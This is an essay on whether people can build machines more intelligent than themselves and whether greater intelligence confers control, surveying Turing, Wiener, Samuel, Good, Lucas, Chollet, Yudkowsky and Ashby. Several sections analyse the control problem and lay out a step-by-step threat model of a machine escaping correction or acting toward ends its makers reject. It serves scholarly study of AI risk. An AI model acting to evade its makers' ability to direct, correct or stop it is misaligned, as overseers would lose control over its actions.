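# Whether people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, and whether greater intelligence brings control

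## Two questions about makers and their machines

Whether people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves is a separate question from whether such a machine would have power over them. The first is about what designers can bring about, and the second is about what greater intelligence does for whoever has it. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other, but the British mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, already distinguished them in 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a passage in which Turing supposed that machines might come to think more intelligently than people, and that people might still keep them subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments".

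### The exchange in *Science*

Nine years later, two Americans, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel, argued in the journal *Science* over whether a machine necessarily stays under its maker's control. Wiener was a mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals and machines. Samuel was an IBM engineer who had written a checkers program that learned to beat him.

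Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected an assumption and an inference that he ascribed to the man in the street. The assumption is that a machine cannot be original, because nothing can come out of it that its makers did not put in. From this, people often infer that a machine must stay subject to its makers, who can interfere with it or change its policy whenever they like. Wiener's own view was that machines sometimes go beyond the limits of the people who design them, which may make them dangerous as well as effective.

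Wiener's argument depends more on time than on intelligence. He granted that people may in principle eventually understand every element of a machine's behaviour. But a machine works much faster than a person over its limited range, so the understanding may come long after the machine has finished. People also need more than the means to change the machine's course, because they must have the information that shows when to use them. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory with a program for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The program need not be cleverer than the owner. Wiener said explicitly that machines often outdo people at tasks without surpassing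 their intelligence in any way.

In his remarks on slavery, Wiener said that a slaveholder wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help him and also completely obedient. He thought nobody could have both: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions. This is thin evidence, because Wiener named no slave or master, and his "must have" marks a guess. The example also depends on more than intelligence. The philosopher is better than his master at argument and advice, which are skills people use to manage each other. He would not have dominated anyone by being better only at geometry. His master also listens to him every day, and he has wishes of his own.

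Samuel replied in the issue of 16 September 1960. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he defended the belief that Wiener had rejected. He argued that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from rare malfunctions, produces only what people have put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer also set. Samuel wrote that to think otherwise is to believe in magic, or to believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

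Samuel and Wiener were partly answering different questions. Samuel's claim is about where a machine's behaviour comes from, and Wiener's is about whether anyone can foresee it and step in, so both can be true. In *God and Golem, Inc*, which he finished in 1963, Wiener conceded that in one sense the designer does build in all of a machine's unexpected intelligence. But he denied that the designer must therefore have foreseen its new habits, because a designer who had foreseen them could easily beat his own machine. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good similarly objected to the saying that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. He thought in 1962 that the saying was becoming less convincing, since programs had found some proofs that were better than any their programmers would have thought of. His example was a proof that the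 base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which compares the triangle with its own mirror image.

Samuel's point about the will is harder to dismiss, though it counts against a different claim. The bottle factory ruins its owner without having a will. But Wiener also feared that machines might come to dominate people, as the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had predicted, and a machine that did so deliberately would need an aim that its makers did not share. Samuel denied that a machine could have an aim of its own. His phrase about subsidiary intentions still allows for an aim that follows from the programmer's by the programmer's own rules, yet which the programmer would reject on seeing it.

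Samuel never came to share Wiener's view. In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called the fears "largely unjustified", although he noted in the same pages that computers had gone well beyond what Wiener expected of them in handling information. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports one apparent exception, Samuel's view that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, which would act independently of them. He guessed that this was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

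That exception now looks more important than he thought. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large artificial neural networks. They are not copies of a brain, but their developers train them on data instead of writing out the rules by which they work. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) places the past decade's advances closer to Wiener's cybernetics of the 1940s than to the 1956 Dartmouth programme, whose founders hoped to describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Samuel's picture of a machine that follows rules specified in advance fits the Dartmouth programme much better than it fits a trained network.

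### More intelligent than whom?

*Intelligence* here means the ability to achieve goals across a range of tasks and environments. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a similar notion, counting as intelligent any complex behaviour that helps to reach goals. The ability comes in degrees, but it may not reduce to a single number. Müller complains that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom seem to assume that it does, which would place all intelligent agents in one ranking, and that neither discusses the matter at length. If there is no such ranking, then for many pairs of agents we can't say which is more intelligent without specifying the task.

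A *field* is a class of tasks that draw on the same knowledge and skills, such as chess, persuasion or protein design. A machine has *narrow superiority* if it does better than the best people in one or a few fields, and *general superiority* if it does so in practically every field, including planning and dealing with people. Bostrom uses the stronger term *superintelligence* for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields of interest.

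There is a further ambiguity in "its makers". The makers of a machine are the people and organisations that design, train and run it, together with the tools they have. One may compare the machine with each of these people separately, with the whole group at work together, or with a civilisation that has libraries, laboratories and other machines. The answers can differ. Suppose that three makers score 9 out of 10 in their own specialities and 2 or 3 in each other's:

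| | Field A | Field B | Field C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker 1 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Maker 2 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 14 |
| Maker 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 14 |
| Machine | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Makers, each in their own field | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

The machine has a higher total than any single maker and beats each of them in two of the three fields, but the group beats it in every field. A group's *collective intelligence* is what its members can solve by working together, as distinct from what its best member can solve.

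The table overstates what the group can do because it leaves out the difficulty of coordination. Three specialists who cannot explain their work to one another may do worse than one competent generalist. Good argued that machines would have an advantage here. Human committees have to communicate through "the slow medium of speech", he wrote, whereas machines with tight enough links could act as one, and whether they were one machine or several would then be a matter of definition. The difference between an individual and a group therefore matters for both people and machines.

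### What counts as control

The claim that superior intelligence brings control over other things can also mean two things. It may mean that ability in one field brings ability in others (*transfer*), so that a chess champion is also good at bridge or at planning a military campaign. Or it may mean that ability brings power over other agents, so that the champion can get a government to do what he wants. Transfer could be common even if power is rare, because able people often work for less able people who have the money or hold office.

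*Control* of a system is the ability to direct it, correct it and stop it. In Wiener's factory, the owner directs the program by setting it to maximise production. He has the power to correct it by lowering the target as unsold bottles pile up, and to stop it by shutting down the line, but he lacks the information he needs to correct it in time. People can also have one of these abilities without another. They could use Turing's switch to stop a machine, but the switch would not help them get useful work out of one that did the wrong thing whenever it was on. Wiener's best-known warning is about direction. He wrote that if people start a machine that they cannot interfere with once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

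The *control problem* is how makers could keep a superintelligence acting in their interests. Müller distinguishes a narrow sense, how people can remain in control of a system once it is superintelligent, from a wider one, how they can make sure the system turns out well by human standards. A machine that reliably did what people wanted, but that nobody could stop, would solve the wider problem but not the narrow one.

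### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Five years after the exchange in *Science*, Good (1965) discussed both superiority and control in a passage that later writers on superintelligence still quote. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" which left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

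In his definition, Good compares the machine with any one man, however clever. But groups design computers, and a machine that surpassed each individual engineer might still design worse computers than a large laboratory does. To get from his definition to an intelligence explosion, Good needs the extra premise that a machine, or several machines acting together, would surpass the group. His earlier remarks on linked machines suggest how he might have supplied it.

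The proviso matters just as much. With it Good conceded that a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity may or may not be docile, so the question of control remains open. He also expected the machine itself to supply the method of control, so people would have to judge its advice on how to restrain it, when by definition it was far better than any of them at such judgements. The proviso is easy to lose in quotation; organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* omits it, leaving a plain statement that the machine is the last invention people need make. Good nevertheless opened the paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century, though nobody did.

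### From "better at X" to "in control"

In full, the inference from superiority to control runs something like this:

1. The machine does better than its makers at X.
2. Ability at X carries over to the fields that matter for power over people, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computer systems.
3. In those fields the machine does better than all the people who might oppose it, working together and with their tools.
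4. The machine has some way of acting on the world, such as a network connection, money, equipment or people who follow its advice.
5. It acts towards an end that its makers would reject, whether or not it has anything that deserves the name of a will.
6. The makers do not notice in time, or their numbers, their resources and their hold on the power supply are not enough to correct or stop it.
7. So the machine, and not its makers, determines what happens.

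Let X be chess. When Wiener wrote in 1960, chess machines played "a fair amateur game"; programs now beat every human player. The first step therefore holds if we compare the program with each of its makers, and it would also hold if we compared it with a committee of grandmasters. It fails if the makers may use their tools, because they can run a second copy of the program, play the moves it chooses and score about the same.

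Transfer is missing altogether. The program is skilled at evaluating positions and searching through possible continuations, which doesn't help it predict whether its operator is about to close the laptop. It therefore can't compete with organised opponents in the way step 3 describes. It can only output moves, and its makers chose its goal of winning the game. Anyone can stop it at any point. An internet connection would supply the fourth step but wouldn't change the others. Samuel took much the same view of his defeats at checkers. According to Burck, he insisted that the computer won by memory, accuracy and speed, and that this did not make it categorically superior to man.

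A generally superior machine is different because it is already better than the best people at planning and at dealing with people, so these abilities don't have to transfer from X. Bostrom starts from such a machine when he argues that a superintelligence would be very hard to control. He still has to show that it could outdo people acting together, that it would have the means to act and a goal they would reject, and that they would fail to stop it.

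Wiener's factory shows that makers can also lose control without any of the first three steps. The bottling program is not better than anyone at planning or persuasion, but it has machinery to act with, it keeps producing when the owner would want it to stop, and he finds out too late. Still, the program does not control him. It cannot keep him from closing the factory once he has seen the accounts, and it has no influence over anything else he does. To have power over its makers, a machine would also have to be able to influence their decisions, as the philosopher in Wiener's other example could.

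## The case that makers cannot build something more intelligent than themselves

The argument that greater intelligence brings control starts from a machine that outperforms its makers. Some writers deny that anyone could build one. Checkers and chess programs already beat the people who wrote them, so the denial is only worth discussing if it concerns intelligence across many fields. These writers disagree about what would prevent people from building such a machine. Some point to limits on what a maker can put into a machine, and others to logic or the mathematics of the brain. The French AI researcher François Chollet points to the limits of any one designer working alone.

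### What the makers put in

In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage planned a general-purpose mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, which he never completed. Ada Lovelace, who published the most detailed account of it, wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Samuel made a version of the same objection in his 1960 reply to Wiener.

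The objection has force because a computer follows rules. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a digital computer as imitating a clerk who follows a book of rules and has no authority to depart from them. A person with enough paper could carry out every step. If the machine reaches a good answer, it seems that whoever wrote the rules must have known how to get there, and that the machine added only speed and accuracy.

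Turing answered that machines often surprised him. He admitted that this was largely because he predicted their behavior carelessly, and he didn't expect the answer to silence a critic. His stronger argument was that the objection wrongly assumes that someone who knows a fact knows all its consequences at once. A person can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon without learning whether White can force a win. Turing had also set up a small program on the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict the next reply from the earlier ones. This shows that a simple program can baffle people who see only its output, but it doesn't show that the program is intelligent, since dice are unpredictable too.

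Turing's discussion of learning is a stronger reply to the objection. He guessed that a machine would need to store at most about a billion binary digits to pass for a person in conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that about sixty programmers would need fifty years, provided that they discarded none of their work. He proposed instead to write a much simpler program, modelled on a child's mind, and to educate it. An experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Reward signals would make the behaviour that preceded them more likely to recur. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

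Lovelace's phrase "know how to order" therefore conflates knowing how to make a machine learn a task with knowing how to do the task well. Samuel knew how to program a machine to learn checkers without knowing how to play as well as it would once it had learned, and the developers of today's large networks are in the same position. Turing himself claimed less. He said that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

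An older principle lies behind Lovelace's objection. In his third *Meditation* (1641), René Descartes held that there must be at least as much reality in the total cause of a thing as in the thing itself, and he used this to argue that only God could have given him the idea of God. Applied to machines, the principle means that no maker can give a machine more intelligence than the maker has, just as nobody can give away more money than he owns. Descartes's critics objected that sun, rain and earth, which are not alive, produce plants and animals. He replied that if an animal had some perfection that sun, rain and earth lacked, they were not its total cause.

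That reply protects the principle, but it also means the principle can't limit how intelligent a machine engineers can build, because they are never its total cause. The causes of a trained network include text that millions of other people wrote and an enormous number of small adjustments made by computers. Descartes's principle doesn't settle how much of the result must already have been in the heads of the people who started the process. In the 1950s the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described how a designer's small choice can set off a much larger search.

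If the principle is instead about immediate makers, evolution is a counterexample. Chollet's *Future of AI*, a chapter in *Deep Learning with Python*, describes the brain as the product of hundreds of millions of years of random trial and error under natural selection, a process with no intelligence. A theist may answer that God worked through evolution, but God could equally work through the engineers. Turing made much the same reply to people who thought that only God could give a machine a soul.

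### Gödel's theorem

A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check whether a proof obeys them. The system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic, there is a statement of arithmetic that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

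For a given system S, he constructed a statement G that amounts to "S does not prove G". If S proved G, that proof could be checked within S, so S would also prove that it had proved G. That is the negation of G, so S would be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore doesn't prove G, and since this is what G means, G is true.

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows no machine equals a human mind. A machine that produces mathematical statements by fixed rules corresponds to a formal system. For any machine someone proposed, Lucas said, he could construct the statement G for its system and see that it is true, though the machine could never prove it. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and concluded that mathematical understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. If they are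 right, a machine would always lack something its makers have.

The weak point is the claim that Lucas can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if S is consistent, then G is true*. The system S can normally prove that conditional too, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960. To go further than S, Lucas must know that S is consistent. He could reasonably claim this for the arithmetic taught in schools, but the S in his argument has to match everything that a human mathematician could ever establish. Nobody could write such a system down, let alone check it. People have been wrong about the consistency of even much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that it led to a contradiction.

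Turing had given a short version of this objection eleven years before Lucas wrote. He accepted that the theorem limits any particular machine, but said people had only asserted, without proof, that no such limit applies to the human intellect. He added that people give wrong answers too often themselves to take much pleasure in a machine's mistakes. Also, anyone who found a question that a machine got wrong would have beaten only that machine, since another might answer it correctly.

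Lucas replied to critics that human inconsistency is harmless because people withdraw a claim when they notice that it contradicts another, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every statement. This describes people fairly, but a machine can withdraw claims too. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, such as a broken circuit, from errors of conclusion, which a machine can make even when every part works perfectly. For instance, a machine that generalises from examples will sometimes print something false. Its circuits follow fixed rules, but the statements it prints need not form a consistent system, and in that case Gödel's theorem does not identify any truth that the machine can never print.

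Lucas's conclusion would also be too weak to show that people can't build something more intelligent than themselves. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example of the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that doesn't make Lucas less intelligent than they are. Similarly, a machine that could never prove its own Gödel statement might still be far better than any person at designing engines, running a company or proving nearly everything else.

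### Machines of a higher class

In a 2012 paper, the American logician Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue against Good's intelligence explosion. Theorists sort machines into classes by what they could compute with unlimited time and memory. The Turing machine, the standard model of a digital computer, can run any ordinary program, but it can't determine in every case whether a given program will eventually stop. A machine that could would belong to a higher class.

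Bringsjord argued that no machine can build one of a higher class than its own. If an ordinary computer wrote a program that solved the halting problem, it could run the program and solve the problem itself, which Turing proved impossible. Bringsjord and Michael Zenzen have also argued, in a book, that human minds belong to a class above Turing machines. If both arguments are right, computers could never match people by building better computers.

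The reasoning about programs is correct, but a machine doesn't need to move to a higher class to become more intelligent. Turing pointed out that, apart from speed, a digital computer with enough storage can do whatever any other can do. Samuel's checkers program and the most capable models of 2026 therefore run on machines of the same class, though strictly every real computer falls below it because its storage is finite. A few lines of code could play perfect chess by following every possible game to its end, but choosing the first move would take longer than the sun will last. A program with a better method can play very well in one minute, which makes it more intelligent in any sense that matters for achieving goals.

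Good's definition requires only a machine that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any person, though Bringsjord might answer that Good promised something more dramatic than speed and better methods. If ordinary computation can do what human minds do, a large enough improvement in method would satisfy the definition. Bringsjord's case against that depends on his separate claim about human minds, which is at least as contested as Lucas's.

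### Minds that nobody can model

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, starts from the brain. In outline, their argument is as follows:

1. To build a machine with human-level intelligence, engineers would have to make software that emulates the human mind.
2. To do that, they would need a mathematical model that predicts how the mind behaves.
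3. The mind is the work of a complex system. Its parts and their interactions change as it runs, it depends on its surroundings, and small differences in it can have large effects.
4. Mathematics provides no such models for complex systems.
5. So nobody can build the machine.

Most of this is more plausible than it may first appear. Physicists can predict a planet's position centuries ahead, but nobody can predict what a particular person will say over dinner. Landgrebe and Smith have good reasons to think better equations would not help.

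The problem is in the argument's first two steps. Turing wanted his definition of a machine to include one that works even though its constructors can't satisfactorily describe how, because they arrived at it by experiment. He also considered the objection that the nervous system isn't a digital machine, and that a tiny error about one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the next. He answered by comparing a digital computer with a differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities. The computer couldn't predict the analyser's exact value for pi, but it could give the right sort of answer by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with the middle value the most likely. Similarly, a machine can be as good as a good chemist without predicting what any actual chemist will do next.

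Landgrebe and Smith argued at length that machines would not master language, and the development of language models has since tested that claim. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion (2026), recalls that researchers spent decades looking for the principles behind human communication and made little progress. Then language models learned to write convincingly, and people still don't know how they do it. He suggests that other phenomena may follow "cloud laws", regularities that are too complex for a person to state but that a machine can exploit. That is a conjecture, and writing like a person is a lesser achievement than thinking as well as one. But language models do show that engineers can reproduce a complicated human ability without first having a theory of it.

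Landgrebe and Smith answer that a trained network is also a mathematical model, fitted by a computer to a sample of past behaviour, and that the past is a poor sample of the future in a system that keeps changing. Chollet's textbook makes a related criticism of deep learning, that a network copes badly with anything unlike its training data because its parameters are frozen after training. It gives the example of a network that had never seen sofas during training and classified a leopard-print one as a leopard.

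Chollet designed ARC, a series of puzzle tests, to measure how well a system deals with novelty, and the results support this view less than the textbook does. Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of an interview he gave in March 2026, reports that language models at first scored under 10% on the original version, even as developers made them vastly larger. Models trained to reason step by step then did far better, and AI agents later mastered the second version. Chollet credits much of the later progress to training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. He doubts that the systems have become more intelligent in his sense, and his third version puts them in small video games without instructions. Even so, the results show that training can carry a system well past the examples it was trained on, and Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on training failing to do this.

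### One designer alone

In a 2017 essay, quoted in Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018), Chollet argues that people cannot build an intelligence greater than their own. He begins with what he calls a purely empirical statement, that billions of human brains have come and gone and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. If one person could do this in a lifetime, he argues, somebody would have done it by now.

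Chollet thought that civilisation, by which he meant billions of brains together with their books, computers, mathematics and institutions, might in time produce artificial brains more intelligent than any one person. He disputed the next step in Good's argument, that such machines could then develop machines greater than themselves. His answer was: "No, no more than any of us can." He expected an AI to be one more contributor to civilisation, much as one more person would be.

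In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from *techne*, a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technological artefacts. In these terms, Chollet claims that building an AI takes techne, and that no individual's intelligence would be enough.

The billions of brains are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because almost none of them belonged to people who were trying to build an intelligent machine, and nobody had a computer to try with until the 1940s. Billions of people had also failed to build an aeroplane by 1902. Chollet is probably still right about the lone designer, because nobody could make a computer, intelligent or not, from raw materials in one lifetime. But that limit applies to most complicated industrial products, so we learn little from it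 about intelligence in particular.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main objection is that Chollet infers the limits of intelligence from the limits of human beings. Yudkowsky asks why the same argument wouldn't rule out humans being much more capable than chimpanzees. No chimpanzee has built a rocket, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that no human could walk on the Moon. He thinks all human brains have nearly the same design, so the small differences between them reveal very little about what a different design could do.

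Chimpanzees did not design people, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone can design an intelligence greater than their own. But it does count against Chollet's other claim, that an AI could do no more than a single person. An AI might differ from a person by more than a person differs from a chimpanzee. If so, what individual people have achieved would be a poor guide to what the AI could build.

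Yudkowsky also tried to state the general rule that Chollet would need, which is roughly that no single agent can get significantly further with a problem than civilisation has. Go is a counterexample. After three days of playing against itself, the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed the knowledge of the game that people had accumulated over many generations. Chollet could reply that Go is a special case, because the program had the complete rules and could play as many practice games as its computers allowed, whereas AI researchers must run expensive experiments and may wait weeks for a result. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this. He guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster, without a matching increase in computing power, might make progress only fifty times faster. On his figures, an AI would still be a far better designer than one person.

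A simpler reason to doubt that one AI equals one person is that, as Noah Smith points out, anyone with enough data centres can run more copies of an AI in parallel, while the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. If civilisation owes its power to many minds and good tools, an AI that can be copied and can work directly with those tools has much of what Chollet thought a single designer lacks.

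Chollet's essay contains another argument, and this one would bind civilisations too. The "no free lunch" theorem says that, averaged over all possible problems, no method of solving them does better than chance. He took this to mean that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence for particular kinds of problem. Yudkowsky answered that the world doesn't present problems at random. He used the example of Laplace's rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of

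(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

of landing heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails this is 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule gains nothing if the coin is fair, but it soon does well with a coin of any other bias. A person is more general still. Shown heads, tails, tails over and over, a person works out the pattern and predicts each toss, while the rule settles on one third for heads and stays there.

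So one predictor can be more general than another in the world as it is, even though neither would be useful in a world of pure noise. This does not require a single scale of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defends the idea of general intelligence while denying that such a scale exists.

### Chollet since 2017

In a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet called science a superhuman problem-solver that already improves itself by producing better instruments and computers. He argued that this self-improvement doesn't explode, because each improvement exposes a new bottleneck, and that science now consumes exponentially more resources to progress at a roughly constant rate. Yudkowsky had already accepted something close to this about recent science, but he blamed human bureaucracies and did not expect a single unified agent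 to have the same trouble.

By March 2026 Chollet had a different account of the limit. In posts that Noah Smith quotes, he described intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and compared increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. He thought clever people are close to this bound but not at it. Machines would have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but he thought people could get most of these from their tools. On this account, a machine can be more intelligent than its makers, but not by much. Smith is unconvinced that tools can give people most of a machine's advantages. He argues that people who collaborate have to compress what they know into words, while a machine that can take in a vast, diffuse pattern whole does not.

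Chollet's forecasts have also changed considerably. In his 2017 essay, he wrote of superhuman AI "developed collectively over centuries". In the interview that Summify summarises, he predicted artificial general intelligence by about 2030 and thought it might need fewer than 10,000 lines of code, working on a large store of knowledge. A few people could write that much code, though the knowledge would still come from civilisation. He also wanted systems that improve themselves without human engineers, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that an AI, like any individual human, could not build a better AI.

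### Which makers the arguments limit

Several of these arguments would apply to any maker, however large the team. The narrow form of Descartes's principle, which evolution contradicts, covers every kind of maker. Lucas, Penrose, and Landgrebe and Smith make arguments about what a computer can do, whoever builds it, so their arguments would not rule out making a greater intelligence from living tissue. Turing excluded such cases from his definition of a machine. He remarked that raising a person from a single skin cell would be a great feat of biology but would not count as constructing a thinking machine. Bringsjord's theorem also applies to every computer, although it rules out only a kind of machine that nobody needs.

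Chollet's 2017 argument is about individuals, and he expressly allowed that a civilisation might do what none of its members could.

Even if Lovelace's objection is completely right, it limits groups less than people usually suppose, because a group could still build a machine more intelligent than each of its members. If the three specialists who each score 9 in their own field and 2 or 3 in the others wrote everything they knew into one program, it could score 9 in all three fields, far above any of them, and still contain nothing that nobody had put in. The objection would only prevent the machine from going beyond the group's combined knowledge, and a machine that learns for itself is not confined to that.

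## The case that a group can build a machine that exceeds it

W. Ross Ashby explained in two papers where a machine could get abilities beyond its makers' combined knowledge. In 1952 he asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer, and answered yes. In 1956 he set out the general method in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier". The chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, in a collection of his writings, reprints the 1956 paper.

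### Selection amplification

Ashby started from the idea that it is easy to produce answers but hard to choose the right ones. Air molecules turn left or right as they collide, and he calculated that if these turns were read as a code, the equation cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1 would appear more than a hundred thousand times a second in every cubic centimetre of air. False equations would appear just as readily. A child who scribbles symbols at random will also write some true equations, and with training he stops writing the false ones, so he becomes less productive but more selective. Ashby saw problem-solving as picking an acceptable answer from a large set of possible ones.

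Ashby expected critics to repeat what was in effect Lovelace's objection. He compared it to an argument medieval engineers might have made, that no machine could amplify a man's power because no lever or pulley gives out more work than a man puts in. Yet a stoker keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal, which releases far more energy when it burns than he spends lifting it, without violating conservation of energy. Ashby proposed that a designer should likewise use a small act of selection to set off a large one.

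He measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose a man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. When he decides on Green, he makes a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

The example explains the arithmetic, but it doesn't illustrate a machine outdoing its designer very well, because the man already knew whom he wanted and the secretary needed only the alphabet. In a closer example, he would ask for any plumber who could come within the hour, and she would ring numbers until somebody agreed. He could then recognise the right plumber without having been able to name him. Also, bits measure how many options a selector rules out, which may have little to do with intelligence. A garden sieve, another of Ashby's examples,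 separates stones from a vast number of grains of soil. Amplification matters for intelligence when the designer can easily state the test but can't easily find anything that passes it.

Ashby's machine works as follows:

1. The designer fixes a test of success.
2. A source of variation, such as a noisy vacuum tube, proposes candidates.
3. The machine tries each candidate and rejects those that fail.
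4. When a candidate passes, the machine blocks the source of variation and keeps what it has.

Ashby had built a small machine of this type, the Homeostat. Its four electrical boxes acted on one another, and each had a needle. When a bystander upset the settings, the machine tried others from a store of about 300,000 combinations until all four needles came to rest in the centre. Ashby had taken the combinations from a table of random numbers without working out which would succeed.

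Ashby had much larger problems in mind, such as how to organise a society so that it would stay stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. A permanent curfew might satisfy the condition about crime without being what the designer wanted, so a designer who amplifies his selection in this way also amplifies any mistake in his test.

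Blind search usually takes far too long. If a solution has a thousand parts with a hundred possible settings each, there are 100^1000 combinations, and a machine that tried a trillion of them every second would still have no practical chance of finding the right one. But if the machine can judge each part separately, it needs only 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one a second. Most real problems lie somewhere between these extremes. Ashby thought designers could also save time by searching in a model instead of the real thing, using existing knowledge, and exploiting continuity. When a small change in the settings makes only a small change in the result, a searcher can tell which direction to search in.

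Modern neural networks depend heavily on continuity. A large network has billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody could test even a tiny fraction of their combinations. Instead, the training program uses calculus to find the small change to each number that would reduce the error, makes all the changes together, and repeats the calculation.

### Does randomness add anything?

In March 1952 Ashby presented his mechanical chess player at one of the Macy conferences on cybernetics in New York. Two engineers, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that randomness adds no information. They argued that if the designer doesn't know which move is best, noise from a vacuum tube won't identify it, and the machine might as well try the moves in a fixed order.

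They were right about the noise. Turing had already compared random and ordered search, using the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Counting up from 51 reaches the answer, 81, on the thirty-first try, while picking numbers at random without keeping track of them takes 149 tries on average. Turing still thought it wise to include a random element in a learning machine. An ordered search may first have to get through an enormous block without any solutions, and when there are many solutions, it matters little that a random search sometimes repeats itself.

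But Ashby's conclusion doesn't depend on the noise being informative, because the machine gets its information from the tests. The designer doesn't need to know any of their results beforehand. Ashby's editors concluded that the true designer of such a machine is the combination of its builder and the environment that sends it information.

This reply works less well for chess, because a program that practises against itself has hardly any environment. The computer works out the result of every practice game from rules that the designer supplied, so in a strict sense no new information comes in. But the designer doesn't know most of what follows from those rules, as Turing pointed out in his answer to Lovelace, and a machine that plays millions of games can discover some of it.

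A pass-or-fail test gives at most one bit of information. Turing saw that this limits teaching by reward and punishment. If a child could learn the poem "Casabianca" only by guessing the words and being hit for each wrong guess, he would be hit many times before he knew it. Designers therefore need either a great many tests that are easy to run or some way to start the machine off with what people already know.

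### From child machines to Go

Turing's plan to educate a child machine is a form of selection amplification in which the experimenter's judgement is the test. Turing himself compared the process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. Ashby also saw a likeness between his own machine and Darwinian selection, although nobody sets the test in nature.

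Samuel's checkers program, which he described in 1959, adjusted part of its own method for judging positions. It added up scores for features such as mobility and control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel listed 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, but he did not know the right weights. The program compared its score for a position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead, and changed the weights to bring the two closer together. One copy kept adjusting its weights while playing against another copy whose weights were fixed, and when the learning copy won, the other took over its weights. Samuel reported that the program could learn to play better than he could in eight to ten hours of machine time, but it could only use features that he had thought of.

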